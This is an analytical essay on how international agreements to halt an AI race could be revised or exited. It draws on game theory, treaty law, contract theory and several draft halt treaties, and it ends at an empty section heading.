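# Unilateral and joint rights to revise an agreement that halts an AI race

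## Races, halts and the ways a promise can be changed

A *halt agreement* stops or caps the development of more capable artificial intelligence (AI) for all its parties, which may be states or companies. Researchers have proposed several, but none is in force. They have focused mostly on the limits, including how much computing power a developer may use and how inspectors would check. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that how parties could leave has received comparatively little attention, although they would care a great deal about it when they signed.

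A *unilateral revision right* lets one party leave the agreement, or suspend or change its own obligations, without the others' consent. A *joint revision right* lets the parties change or end the agreement only if every party whose consent the rules require agrees. A halt does little good if any party can leave as soon as it would benefit from doing so, so drafters have to restrain unilateral rights somehow. It is much less obvious whether they also need to restrain joint rights.

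### Why a race is hard to stop

An *AI race* is a contest in which each developer or state goes faster than it would like because it fears a rival will overtake it. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off than if both had made the other move. Here, two states, A and B, can each halt or race, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

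| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

These numbers only rank the outcomes and are not measurements. A state that races while its rival halts gets 4 because it gains a military and commercial lead, and the rival gets 0. If both halt, each gets 3 because they forgo some early benefits of AI but escape its worst risks. If both race, each gets 1 because neither gains a lasting lead and both run the risks.

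If B halts, A gets 3 by halting and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by halting and 1 by racing. Whatever B does, A gets one point more by racing, and the same holds for B. So both race and get 1 each, when both could have had 3 by halting. The two states' combined payoff is 6 if both halt, 4 if only one races and 2 if both race.

The result could change if governments ranked the outcomes differently. Suppose both states think that racing to advanced AI would probably end badly even for the state that raced, and so value racing alone at 2 instead of 4. Halting is then the best reply to a rival that halts (3 against 2), though racing is still the best reply to one that races (1 against 0). Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. It is a milder problem because each side will keep the halt if it trusts the other to do so. How seriously governments take the risk therefore matters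 as much as how much they want the lead. Finke assumes that the signatories would rate the danger from AI about as highly as states rated nuclear war in the 1960s, and infers that the more firmly they believed in the danger, the less they would worry about their sovereignty. The table's symmetry is also a simplification. Finke takes American models to be about seven months ahead of China's, and a leader that halts gives up an advantage that a follower does not have.

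### Defection and credible commitment

*Defection* means that one party breaks or leaves the agreement to get ahead, which is the step from 3 to 4 in the table. It includes both a secret training run and a lawful withdrawal, because the payoffs are the same if the other party keeps to the halt. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, regard defection as a substantial risk for any AI agreement because some actors may see a strategic benefit in breaking it.

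If two states only promise to halt, the payoffs in the table stay the same. The states need a *credible commitment*, a promise that others have reason to believe its maker will keep when breaking it becomes tempting. Usually that means lowering the payoff from defection. Suppose the other parties detect a defector with probability *p* and can then impose a penalty *c*. The average payoff from racing alone is then 4 − *pc*, which falls below 3 once *pc* is greater than 1. A penalty of 2 points is therefore enough if the others are more likely than not to detect the defection.

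Verification research aims to raise *p*. Scher and Thiergart define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Their examples include inspectors who count the chips in a data centre, chips that report their own location, and limits on how fast groups of chips can exchange data. In 2024 they judged that the great majority of these methods still needed years of research, though physical access could often substitute for missing technology.

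The size of *c* is harder to engineer. Some writers imagine the parties holding keys that can shut down each other's AI infrastructure. Finke assumes the less favorable case, in which no such keys exist and a violator mostly loses reputation. Reputation is especially valuable while states with advanced AI and states without it can still gain from trading with each other, and Finke calls those gains uncertain.

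Repeating the game can also make a promise to halt credible. Suppose A and B play every year, each halting until the other races and then racing for good. A party that defects gets 4 once and 1 in every later year, while a party that keeps halting gets 3 every year. If a payoff next year is worth a fraction *d* of the same payoff this year, halting is at least as good as defecting when 3/(1 − *d*) is at least 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). This requires only that *d* be at least one third, which is a low bar. But the result holds only if the injured party can still retaliate the next year, and a permanently decisive lead in AI would prevent that. In that case the single-round table applies, and the agreement has to rely on detection and penalties.

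### Seven ways to change an obligation

Finke considers a halt that caps the computing power used to train any one AI system. Loosening the agreement then means raising the cap, and raising it far enough amounts to ending the agreement. Seven things can happen to a state's duty to respect the cap.

| Change | What happens | Can one party do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | A party trains above the cap; its duty stands | Yes in practice, never by right |
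| Suspension | The cap stops applying for a time; the agreement survives | Only under a clause that allows it or on special legal grounds, such as another party's serious breach |
| Withdrawal with notice | A party announces that it is leaving and is free when the notice runs out | Yes, if the agreement permits withdrawal |
| Reinterpretation | The words stay and their accepted meaning shifts | It can adopt its own reading but cannot impose it on the others |
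| Amendment | The parties rewrite the cap | No |
| Expiry | The cap lapses on a date fixed at the start | Nobody needs to act, but one refusal may be enough to prevent renewal |
| Termination by consent | All the parties end the agreement | No |

Withdrawal with notice is the simplest unilateral revision right. The notice period determines how much a party gains by using it. A state that leaves overnight may get a payoff close to 4, but if it has to wait, its rivals can restart their own programmes and the likely payoffs move towards 1 each. Finke bases the notice period on how long an outsider that has acquired enough chips to rival the signatories would need to build the facilities for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, so Finke recommends four months' notice. That is fairly short, since about 72 per cent of the 86 international agreements in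 an earlier survey by Koremenos and Nau had longer periods.

Reinterpretation is easier to overlook. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted American and Soviet missile defences, allowed testing that most people had understood it to forbid, although the text had not changed. A training cap would be open to the same kind of reinterpretation. Scher and Thiergart use the size of the initial training run, or pre-training, as a rough proxy for risk, and add that states may later need to coordinate on post-training and on running finished models too. A party that read "training" as pre-training alone could do a great deal of post-training while claiming to respect the cap. If all the parties agree on a new reading, however, they have in effect amended the agreement without writing a new text.

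An expiry date is easy to verify, but it may be less neutral than it looks. The parties choose the date jointly, but each may then be able to end the agreement alone by refusing to renew it. Finke adds that developers who expect no renewal can spend the last months preparing to sprint, and that the date gives lobbyists a target.

States have written far more about one state withdrawing from a treaty than about all parties ending it together. Finke reviewed a set of arms control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly contain a procedure for a state that wants to leave before the treaty has reached its goal.

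### The default rules of treaty law

Where a treaty has no clause of its own on these points, lawyers turn to the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. It applies to written agreements between states, so it would not cover a pact among AI companies. China is a party, while the United States signed but never ratified it. The United States does accept much of the Convention as customary law, which applies to states whether or not they have joined. In 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice found that Articles 60 to 62 reflect customary law in many respects.

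Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the joint right. A treaty may end, or a party may leave it, as the treaty provides or "at any time by consent of all the parties", after consultation with any other states that have agreed to be bound. A clause declaring a halt permanent would therefore hold only as long as at least one party insisted on it.

A party acting alone has less freedom. Under Article 56, if a treaty has no provision on ending or leaving it, no state may withdraw unless the parties evidently intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state that does have this right must still give at least twelve months' notice, three times the period that Finke recommends for AI. Drafters who want to prevent withdrawal can therefore largely do so by omitting a withdrawal clause, but an explicit ban would be better because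 states could dispute what "the nature of the treaty" implies.

Article 60 deals with material breach, meaning a repudiation of the treaty without legal ground or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. In a treaty between two states, a material breach by one entitles the other to suspend or terminate it. In a treaty among many, the remaining parties can end it for everyone only if they are unanimous, but a state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If the treaty is one in which a material breach by one party radically changes the position of all the others, any innocent party may suspend its own obligations altogether. The lawyers who prepared the text had disarmament treaties in mind, and a halt on AI would very probably qualify, since a single state that races puts every other at 0. A material breach by one party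 can therefore give each of the others a unilateral right to suspend its obligations.

Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances. A state may invoke such a change only if the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. It may not invoke a change that its own breach caused. Finke thinks the most likely case for a halt agreement is that a state outside it gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories have. That would be a serious change, but negotiators would discuss it from the first day, so a party would have some difficulty claiming afterwards that nobody had foreseen it. In the Danube case, the Court rejected Hungary's plea under this heading and said that such pleas should succeed only in exceptional cases. Neither Article 60 nor Article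 62 ends a treaty automatically. The state has to notify the others of its claim and, except in special urgency, give them at least three months to object.

### Where things stand

No state is currently under a halt agreement. The nearest diplomatic development is a dialogue between the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, and it sets no limits. They first held it in September 2026, during the eighth round of their trade talks, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's remarks in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington later that month, and the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and open a communication channel for AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that the next round will take place in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater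 Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official wordings side by side, and they differ slightly. The Chinese wording uses "AI", while the American wording uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for the technology. The White House also promised the next exchange "by" November rather than in November.

Neither side committed to building less or more slowly. Even the duty to warn is vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would call for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. In the same report, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested that the September results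 might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. That comes closer to a limit than anything from September. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Vienna Convention does not cover oral understandings, and no published term prevents either leader from dropping this one. Trump also said at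 the summit that he opposed "globalist regulation" of a technology he called "almost completely good", which does not suggest that he ranks the dangers as Finke's signatories would.

Bessent said on the 10th that he expected the two sides to use the exchange due in November to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, gave the date as the 27th. Three days earlier, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, proposed that later talks cover what developers must do before they release a system. News searches in English and Chinese up to 4 December found no report that the session had taken place or of any result. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the unfinished business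 AsiaOne mentions is about tariffs.

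## Why blocking unilateral exit may be enough

Governments that negotiated a halt would have to decide how hard to make it to undo. They could try to make it irrevocable, so that nobody could ever lift it. Or they could keep a joint right to revise it and give up their unilateral ones. A halt that the parties can revise together sounds weaker, but there is an argument that it would stop a race just as well:

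1. A party races because it fears that another party will gain by moving alone.
2. A change that needs a party's consent cannot leave that party behind against its will.
3. So a halt that the parties can revise only together removes the fear as well as an irrevocable halt does.
4. The revisable halt also lets the parties correct mistakes.

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument. Its parts come from the economics of bargaining and from a dispute among lawyers and economists over whether people should be able to sign contracts they cannot later change.

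The inference about fear depends on what each party can guarantee itself. Suppose B worries about A. An irrevocable halt forbids A from ever racing, while a joint rule lets A race only if B agrees. By always refusing, B can get exactly what the irrevocable halt would have given it, so the joint rule adds only outcomes that B has agreed to. This argument holds if B would notice A racing without permission, if B is free to refuse, and if the prospect of later changes does not affect how anyone behaves beforehand.

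### What the argument takes for granted

Opponents of a halt often argue from fear that a rival will keep going. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) gives an example. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba had since announced a roadmap to superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment, and that halting alone would hand "an enormous advantage to China". This is a strong objection to a halt by the United States alone, but it is much weaker if the halt also binds China.

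Temptation, as well as fear, can lead a government to race. In the payoffs used earlier, A does better by racing even when it is sure that B will halt. A joint rule addresses both motives, because once A loses the right to act on the temptation, B has less to fear. The rule offers little to a government that wants advanced AI soon for benefits such as medicine or economic growth, however slowly its rivals go. Such a government would see the others' veto only as a drawback and would probably not sign.

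The claim about consent assumes that the parties detect cheating, since a state could train a forbidden system in secret without asking anyone's permission. But a state could break an irrevocable halt in the same way, so weak inspection is mostly a problem for halts in general, not a reason to prefer an irrevocable one. An irrevocable halt is easier to inspect in one respect, because inspectors can treat any very large new data centre as suspicious when the cap can never rise. If the cap may rise next year, a government can say that it is building early for the new limit, which inspectors will find hard to disprove.

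Consent also has to be informed. Suppose A and B agree to raise the training cap tenfold because both believe they are level, but A's researchers have quietly found a method that gets three times as much out of the same computing power. B will fall behind even though it agreed to the change. The verification methods that Scher and Thiergart describe mostly concern chips and data centres, and counting hardware does not reveal a better algorithm. Consent also has to be free, and it is not free if one party agrees only because the other threatens to withdraw.

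Finally, the argument covers only the parties whose consent the rules require. If A and B agree to resume and this harms everyone else, the four steps don't account for that harm.

### Three rules in three situations

The table shows how much the choice of rule could matter. The joint and irrevocable columns assume that the halt is properly enforced. As before, A's payoff comes first.

| Situation | Irrevocable halt | Joint revision | Unilateral revision |
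|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Safe development becomes possible | 3, 3 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |
| An outsider breaks out | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Under unilateral revision, each state may leave immediately, so both race from the start. By the time circumstances change, there is no halt left to revise, and each state gets a payoff of 1 in every row.

In the middle row, researchers find a way to build more capable AI safely. A and B get 5 each if they resume together, but an irrevocable halt keeps them at 3. In the bottom row, a state outside the agreement starts building systems more advanced than A and B have. If A and B stay halted, they both fall behind and get 0. If they resume together, they get 2 each, which is worse than a halt that everyone respects but better than falling behind.

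Joint revision scores at least as well as the other two rules in every row. It scores 2 points more than the irrevocable halt whenever one of the two changes occurs, so if the chance of a change is one in four, it scores half a point more on average. When an outsider breaks out, the irrevocable halt scores even lower than a failed halt.

These payoffs make the joint rule look better than it is. The states get 5 each only if they resume together, and simply ending the agreement would not ensure that, because each state would again be free to move first and tempted to do so. To resume together, they would have to replace the cap with a higher common cap and keep the inspectors.

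The table also leaves out mistaken revisions. Suppose the parties wrongly believe that they can now develop AI safely, and lift the halt. If they end up racing, each drops from 3 to 1, a loss of 2 points. Since a well-founded revision gains 2 points, the joint rule is still better if well-founded revisions are more likely than mistaken ones. But if the mistake ends in a catastrophe that each state would put at −17, the loss is 20 points, and well-founded revisions have to be more than ten times as likely. If a halt lasts too long, the parties can still lift it a year late, but they may have no chance to correct a resumption that came too early. This is a reason to make the joint right difficult to use, but it doesn't show that nobody should have the right.

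The unilateral column also makes a unilateral right look worse than it has to be, because it assumes instant exit. If a state that has to give notice still gets ahead with probability *x*, it gets 4 in that case and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 3*x* on average. This is less than the 3 it gets by staying if *x* is below two thirds. A notice period such as the four months that Finke recommends could therefore make a unilateral right much less dangerous, provided the rival can catch up in that time.

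### Binding oneself, and who can release the promise

The idea that a party can gain by giving up its own freedom owes much to the economist Thomas Schelling. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows this, so he doesn't believe the buyer who insists on the lower price. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000. The seller can see that the buyer won't pay that, and has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

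Schelling noticed a weakness in the trick. The seller can go to the third person, offer him a modest sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses. The third person wins nothing if the house sells at that price, so he may as well take the money. If everyone who can release the buyer joins the negotiation, the price is as open to bargaining as before. The bet works better if the third person is hard to reach, or if the buyer has bet with so many people that buying them all off would cost too much.

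In a jointly revisable halt between two states, B holds the power to release A. The joint rule would be worth very little if A could easily compensate B for its release. But unlike the man who took the bet, B loses a great deal if A races. When A races alone, it gains 1 point and B loses 3. Even if A gave B its whole gain, B would still be 2 points worse off than under the halt, so no transfer would be acceptable to both.

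Whether A could pay B to let it race alone depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 7 to A and left B with 0, A could promise B half, giving each 3.5 instead of 3. But B would be foolish to rely on A to pay once A had the lead, so they might not reach a deal even when both could gain from one.

Schelling also gives a reason to prefer irrevocability. He wrote that in bargaining "freedom may be freedom to capitulate", and one of his examples was a Yale rule that protected instructors from pressure to change recorded grades by forbidding them to do it. A government that has no power to agree to a resumption is likewise a poor target for pressure. But it can get some of that protection without giving up the power permanently. In another of Schelling's examples, American negotiators could hold firm because Congress would not meet in time to change the law that bound them. A government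 that needs its legislature's approval to loosen a halt would have a similar excuse.

The ability to commit credibly can stabilise agreements that benefit everyone, but it also makes threats more effective. Leskelä makes this point about bargaining between future AI systems in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, and it applies to states too. The parties therefore have a reason to bind themselves only as far as stopping the race requires, and the joint rule goes no further than that.

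### Contracts that even the parties cannot change

The best-developed case against the joint rule comes from contract law. In *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments*, Jolls (1997) argued that two parties may both be better off if the law holds them to their original contract even when both later want to change it. She proposed letting parties, at least sophisticated ones, sign contracts that they cannot modify. If she is right, A and B may have been unwise to keep the power to lift a halt, even if both later want to lift it.

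Davis (2006), in *The Demand for Immutable Contracts*, explains how this can happen with the example of a software developer who agrees to build a website for a retailer. The retailer cannot observe the developer's effort, so it offers a bonus that depends on how many people visit the site in its first six months. Once the developer has finished, but before the visitors arrive, both sides would like to replace the uncertain bonus with a fixed fee, because the work is done and the developer dislikes the risk more than the retailer does. But a developer who expected this change all along would have had no reason to work hard, so the bonus motivates the developer only if the parties cannot later agree to drop it.

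A halt could fail in the same way. Suppose A and B agree to keep the cap until researchers can show that more capable systems would remain under human control. The condition is partly meant to give governments and companies a reason to pay for that research. After ten years without an answer, both governments grow impatient and agree to waive the condition. If the companies had expected a waiver, many would have spent those ten years preparing to build the next system instead of funding the research.

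For illustration, suppose the research has a 40 per cent chance of success under a condition nobody can waive, but only a 20 per cent chance if people expect a waiver. Success is worth 5 to each party and continued halting is worth 3. The fixed condition then gives each party 3.8 on average and the waivable one 3.4, even if the parties never waive it. Neither party has cheated or left the other behind, so removing the fear of a rival does not prevent this loss.

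Davis describes other cases in which a firm may want to rule out changes. In August, when it is too late for the retailer to hire someone else, the developer might threaten to stop work unless the retailer pays more. A developer that expects to reopen the price can also win the job with a bid below its costs. Similarly, a government might sign a very strict cap because it expects to talk the others into a looser one. Firms may also want unchangeable contracts to keep competitors out. A supplier can charge its customers a penalty for switching to a newcomer, but the penalty deters newcomers less if supplier and customer can agree to waive it. Penalties against a state that breaks a halt would also deter less if the others could agree to waive them.

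Davis nevertheless concludes that few firms want contracts of this kind. He found no reported case of anyone asking an English or American court to enforce a ban on later changes to a two-party contract. One explanation is that the courts would refuse, since under the common law the parties to a contract cannot give up their power to change it by agreement. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention sets a similar rule for treaties. But Davis argues that firms could get around the common-law rule by promising to give the benefits of any later change to a trust with a very large number of beneficiaries, which would leave them little reason to make the change. He saw no indication that anyone did this.

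He gives several reasons why firms might not bother to make a contract unchangeable, and some of them apply to a halt. A contract that allows good changes and forbids bad ones is hard to write, because the parties would have to describe the good ones in advance. His example of a term that is hard to define is an "unusually severe" downturn, and "adequate evidence of control over advanced AI" would be much harder. Asking for an unchangeable contract may also reveal a weakness. A customer who wants one may have few other suppliers, and a state that wants a permanent halt may expect to lose its lead. The parties can also disguise a change as something else, as governments could by agreeing to reinterpret a training cap.

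The experience of firms is some evidence that people who can change their agreements together seldom regret it. But Davis also lists substitutes that firms can rely on, such as their reputation with other customers and courts that refuse to enforce some modifications. Governments have weaker versions of these, and a failed website does far less harm than a premature return to an AI race. Davis claims only that the current law has a plausible justification.

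One of his examples suggests a compromise. English law lets the beneficiaries of a trust end it if they all agree, even if the trust's founding document forbids it, and Canadian courts have followed this rule. Canadian financiers sometimes need a trust that will last, so they name a very large group as beneficiaries, such as all the members of a local charity. The beneficiaries keep their joint right, but in practice they will never all agree to use it. Drafters of a halt could likewise adjust how hard revision is by choosing how many governments must agree, since two could revise their agreement over a weekend but fifty would need years.

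Revisable halts may also attract more signatories. According to *Designing Contract Modification*, a party that expects its bargaining power to improve may refuse to sign a contract, or delay signing, unless it can hope to modify the terms later. A country that expects to catch up in chip manufacturing within five years might likewise reject a permanent halt that froze it in second place but accept one that it could reopen with the others' consent. If the alternative is five more years of racing, an early halt that the parties can revise could be better than a permanent one that comes later.

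### A promise that its maker could change alone

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, provides a test of the claim that parties race because they fear being overtaken. It had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic could change the policy without anyone else's consent, and in February 2026 it dropped the pledge in version 3.0. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that under the new version Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

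The new exception fits the claim about fear fairly well, because a company that only wanted to sell more would have little reason to make its decision depend on how far ahead it was. But pausing would have cost Anthropic revenue even if every rival had stopped too, so commercial motives may also have played a part.

The episode is weaker evidence about revision rights. Anthropic's rivals had made no matching promise, so it had promised to halt while others raced, an outcome worth 0 in the earlier table. An irrevocable pledge would have kept Anthropic in that position and left one fewer developer in the race. A joint rule could not have applied because, without an agreement, nobody had both a right to refuse a revision and a reason to use it. The case shows that a one-sided promise may not last under competition, but not how long a mutual promise would last if each company could leave on its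 own.

States face a harder version of the same problem. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use far superior AI to threaten their survival. The "power shift" problem is that a promise made today has to hold when the United States is much stronger and today's penalties look trivial. The "type shift" problem is that governments and the aims of the people in them change, so even a sincere promise may not bind a successor. Public promises help a little, because breaking them damages a government's reputation. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit.

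A joint rule considerably reduces the risk from changes of government. Suppose each of two governments has a 20 per cent chance of turning reckless over the next decade, independently of the other. If either could end the halt alone, there would be a 36 per cent chance that at least one reckless government could end it. If both had to agree, the chance that both were reckless would be 4 per cent. The real figure would probably be higher, since the same scientific breakthrough or economic slump could change minds in both governments at once, and only an irrevocable halt guards against that.

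Neither rule does much about a shift in power. A state with an overwhelming lead could ignore a permanent treaty as easily as one that requires others' consent to revise. Patell and Guest discuss "foreclosure guarantees", actions after which the United States would find it very difficult or impossible to threaten others' survival. Making a halt irrevocable in practice, rather than only on paper, might require something similar, such as destroying the factories that make advanced chips.

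### When a state would halt anyway

So far the argument has assumed that each state would race if it could. Roussel and colleagues challenge this with a model in which two states each choose once between racing and pausing. Racing is faster but carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that harms both. Pausing removes the risk but is temporary, so one state still develops superintelligence eventually. A safe win is worth 1, and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing. The harm from a catastrophe, *C*, is measured on the same scale, so a *C* of 2 means a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. Technological uncertainty is measured by *σ*. When it is low, even a small advantage in speed or capability nearly decides the race.

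For two equally capable states, a state should pause alongside a pausing rival if *C* is at least (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*)) × ½ − 1. It should pause even against a racing rival if *C* is at least (0.85*W*/0.15) × (e^(0.15/*σ*) − 1) × ½ − 1. For the three combinations of *W* and *σ* that Roussel and colleagues chart, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage *W* | Uncertainty *σ* | Least *C* for pausing if the rival pauses | Least *C* for pausing even if the rival races |
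|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, the two states race if both put *C* below 1.6, and a unilateral right to leave would undo any halt. If both put it above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, so a unilateral right would do no harm because neither would want to use it. Between those figures they are in the assurance game described earlier, and a unilateral right is safe only while each trusts the other to stay. A false report that one was preparing to leave could restart the race. Removing the right, or requiring long notice before a state uses it, would make that trust easier.

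When the states are unequal, the one behind is harder to keep paused. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both paused, with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1. The leader should pause even against a racing rival if *C* is at least 1.4, but the follower should join the pause only if *C* is at least 3.6. Between those values, the leader halts and the follower races in the hope of overtaking. Restricting the follower's right to withdraw would then help a great deal, while restricting the leader's would add little.

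The model comes from a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban. The model also assumes that its two states agree on the cost of catastrophe, while real governments may differ widely. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of *C* are rising. They cite a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 per cent of Americans believed that AI poses risks to humanity, and the executive order on AI safety that President Biden signed that October. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such polls show that people are worried, but we cannot infer from them whether a government would put *C* at 1 or at 9.

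For revision rights, the model's most important simplification is that each state chooses only once. A state under a halt could reconsider every year, and safety research would change the payoffs. Suppose that after some years racing carries a 5 per cent risk instead of 15. With *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, the minimum *C* that equal states need to keep pausing together rises from 1.6 to 2.9. Two states with *C* at 2 would have been content to halt at first, but each would now do better by leaving, even if the other stayed. A unilateral right to leave that was harmless when they signed would therefore become dangerous as safe development came within reach.

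## Who may revise the proposed AI agreements

Four published proposals for halt agreements discuss revision in some detail, and all four let a single state leave after giving notice. They differ more over who may change the limits for everyone else.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) is the earliest of the four, a short treaty that bans training above a fixed amount of computing power. A longer draft appeared in September 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is another draft, published two months later for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),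 which campaigns for such a ban. Finke's proposal outlines how a halt should end but is not a full treaty text.

### Changing the text

*Article XIV* of the September draft from If Anyone Builds It sets the rules for amendments. Any party may propose an amendment, but the parties formally consider it only if at least a third of them support doing so. The amendment then needs the acceptance of every party, with no votes against. The process is quicker if the Executive Council, a smaller governing body, recommends the change. It then takes effect unless a party rejects it within 90 days, so a government with no strong view doesn't need to act.

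Unanimity among many governments is very hard to get. If 50 governments each had an independent 95 per cent chance of accepting a sensible change, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only about 8 per cent. With two governments, it would be about 90 per cent.

Under the November draft, an Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, may revise the agreement by consensus. Other parties have no vote, though the Council may invite some of them to its debates. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement can respond fastest if few parties have to approve a change.

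A two-member Council offers some protection against short-term pressure to loosen the agreement, since a new government in Washington would still have to persuade Beijing. The protection is weaker once both governments want to loosen it, because no other member can slow them down. In the earlier example, the chance that both governments turned reckless was 4 per cent. With a third member holding a veto, the chance that all three turned reckless would be 0.8 per cent.

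The power to revise also affects how long a halt drafters can initially propose. Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare for a halt that could last decades, because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe, but they accept that leaders may later decide a shorter one is enough.

### Changing the cap

Much of the practical power in these drafts lies in the cap on training, which is measured in floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. The November draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was already in public use, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

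The drafters expect to adjust these numbers, partly because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power. In the November draft, a Coalition Technical Body makes the changes, and either Council member, the United States or China, may veto them. The body's Director-General can change the cap immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Either country could therefore stop an emergency tightening from lasting longer than that. The Director-General has some protection from pressure by one government, because recall is a Council decision and so presumably needs both members' agreement.

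The September draft has a looser rule for technical matters, under which the treaty's staff may change definitions and methods with a majority vote of the Council. If the cap counts as a definition, as it does in the November draft, a majority of the Council could raise it. A change to a sentence in the body of the treaty would need every party's consent. Fundamental changes to the purpose of an article, or to the voting rules, still require a full amendment. A government that opposed a very large increase in the cap would probably argue that the increase changed the treaty's purpose.

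In Miotti's treaty, states meet at least once a year to review the cap, which also starts at 10²⁴ operations. An international agency that the parties promise to negotiate would have the power to adjust the cap. It may lift the cap if it has "compelling evidence" that advanced AI can be built and deployed safely. But the agency would also research how to control powerful AI, so it would be judging its own work, and the treaty gives states no vote on the decision. The treaty also has no general amendment article, so under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, an amendment would bind only the parties that accepted it.

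### Leaving with or without the chips

Both 2025 drafts require twelve months' notice of withdrawal. In the September draft, If Anyone Builds It's *Article XV* lets a state leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state judges this for itself, so the condition is a weak restraint, and its obligations during the notice year matter much more. It must hand over its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently inoperable, until inspectors can certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. MIRI's *Summary* describes a similar rule in the November draft, under which the Council and the technical body may act during the notice year to remove the departing state's capacity to pursue superintelligence, and that state must cooperate.

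This largely removes the gain from leaving. In the earlier payoffs, a state that left after giving notice got 1 + 3*x* on average, where *x* was its chance of getting ahead. For a state without chips, *x* is close to zero. Each state formally has a unilateral right to leave, but a state that obeyed the rules could not use it to restart the race.

A great power that wanted to race would be tempted to keep its chips. The other members would then have to rely on the measures available against any violator, which in the November draft range from sanctions to sabotage and military strikes. If a withdrawing Council member kept its veto through the notice year, it could also block Council action against itself.

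Finke proposes a different rule, withdrawal on four months' notice, so that a signatory could respond if an outsider started to catch up. He would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. He notes that the United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and that many states still do not recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By contrast, he regards the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which no party could leave for about 14 years, as a relative success.

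In the 2025 drafts, leaving would be a poor way to keep pace with an outsider, because the leaver would have to give up the chips it needed. The parties would have to loosen the cap together instead. Two Council members might agree to that in time, but a change that needed every party's acceptance might come too late.

### Conditions written in advance

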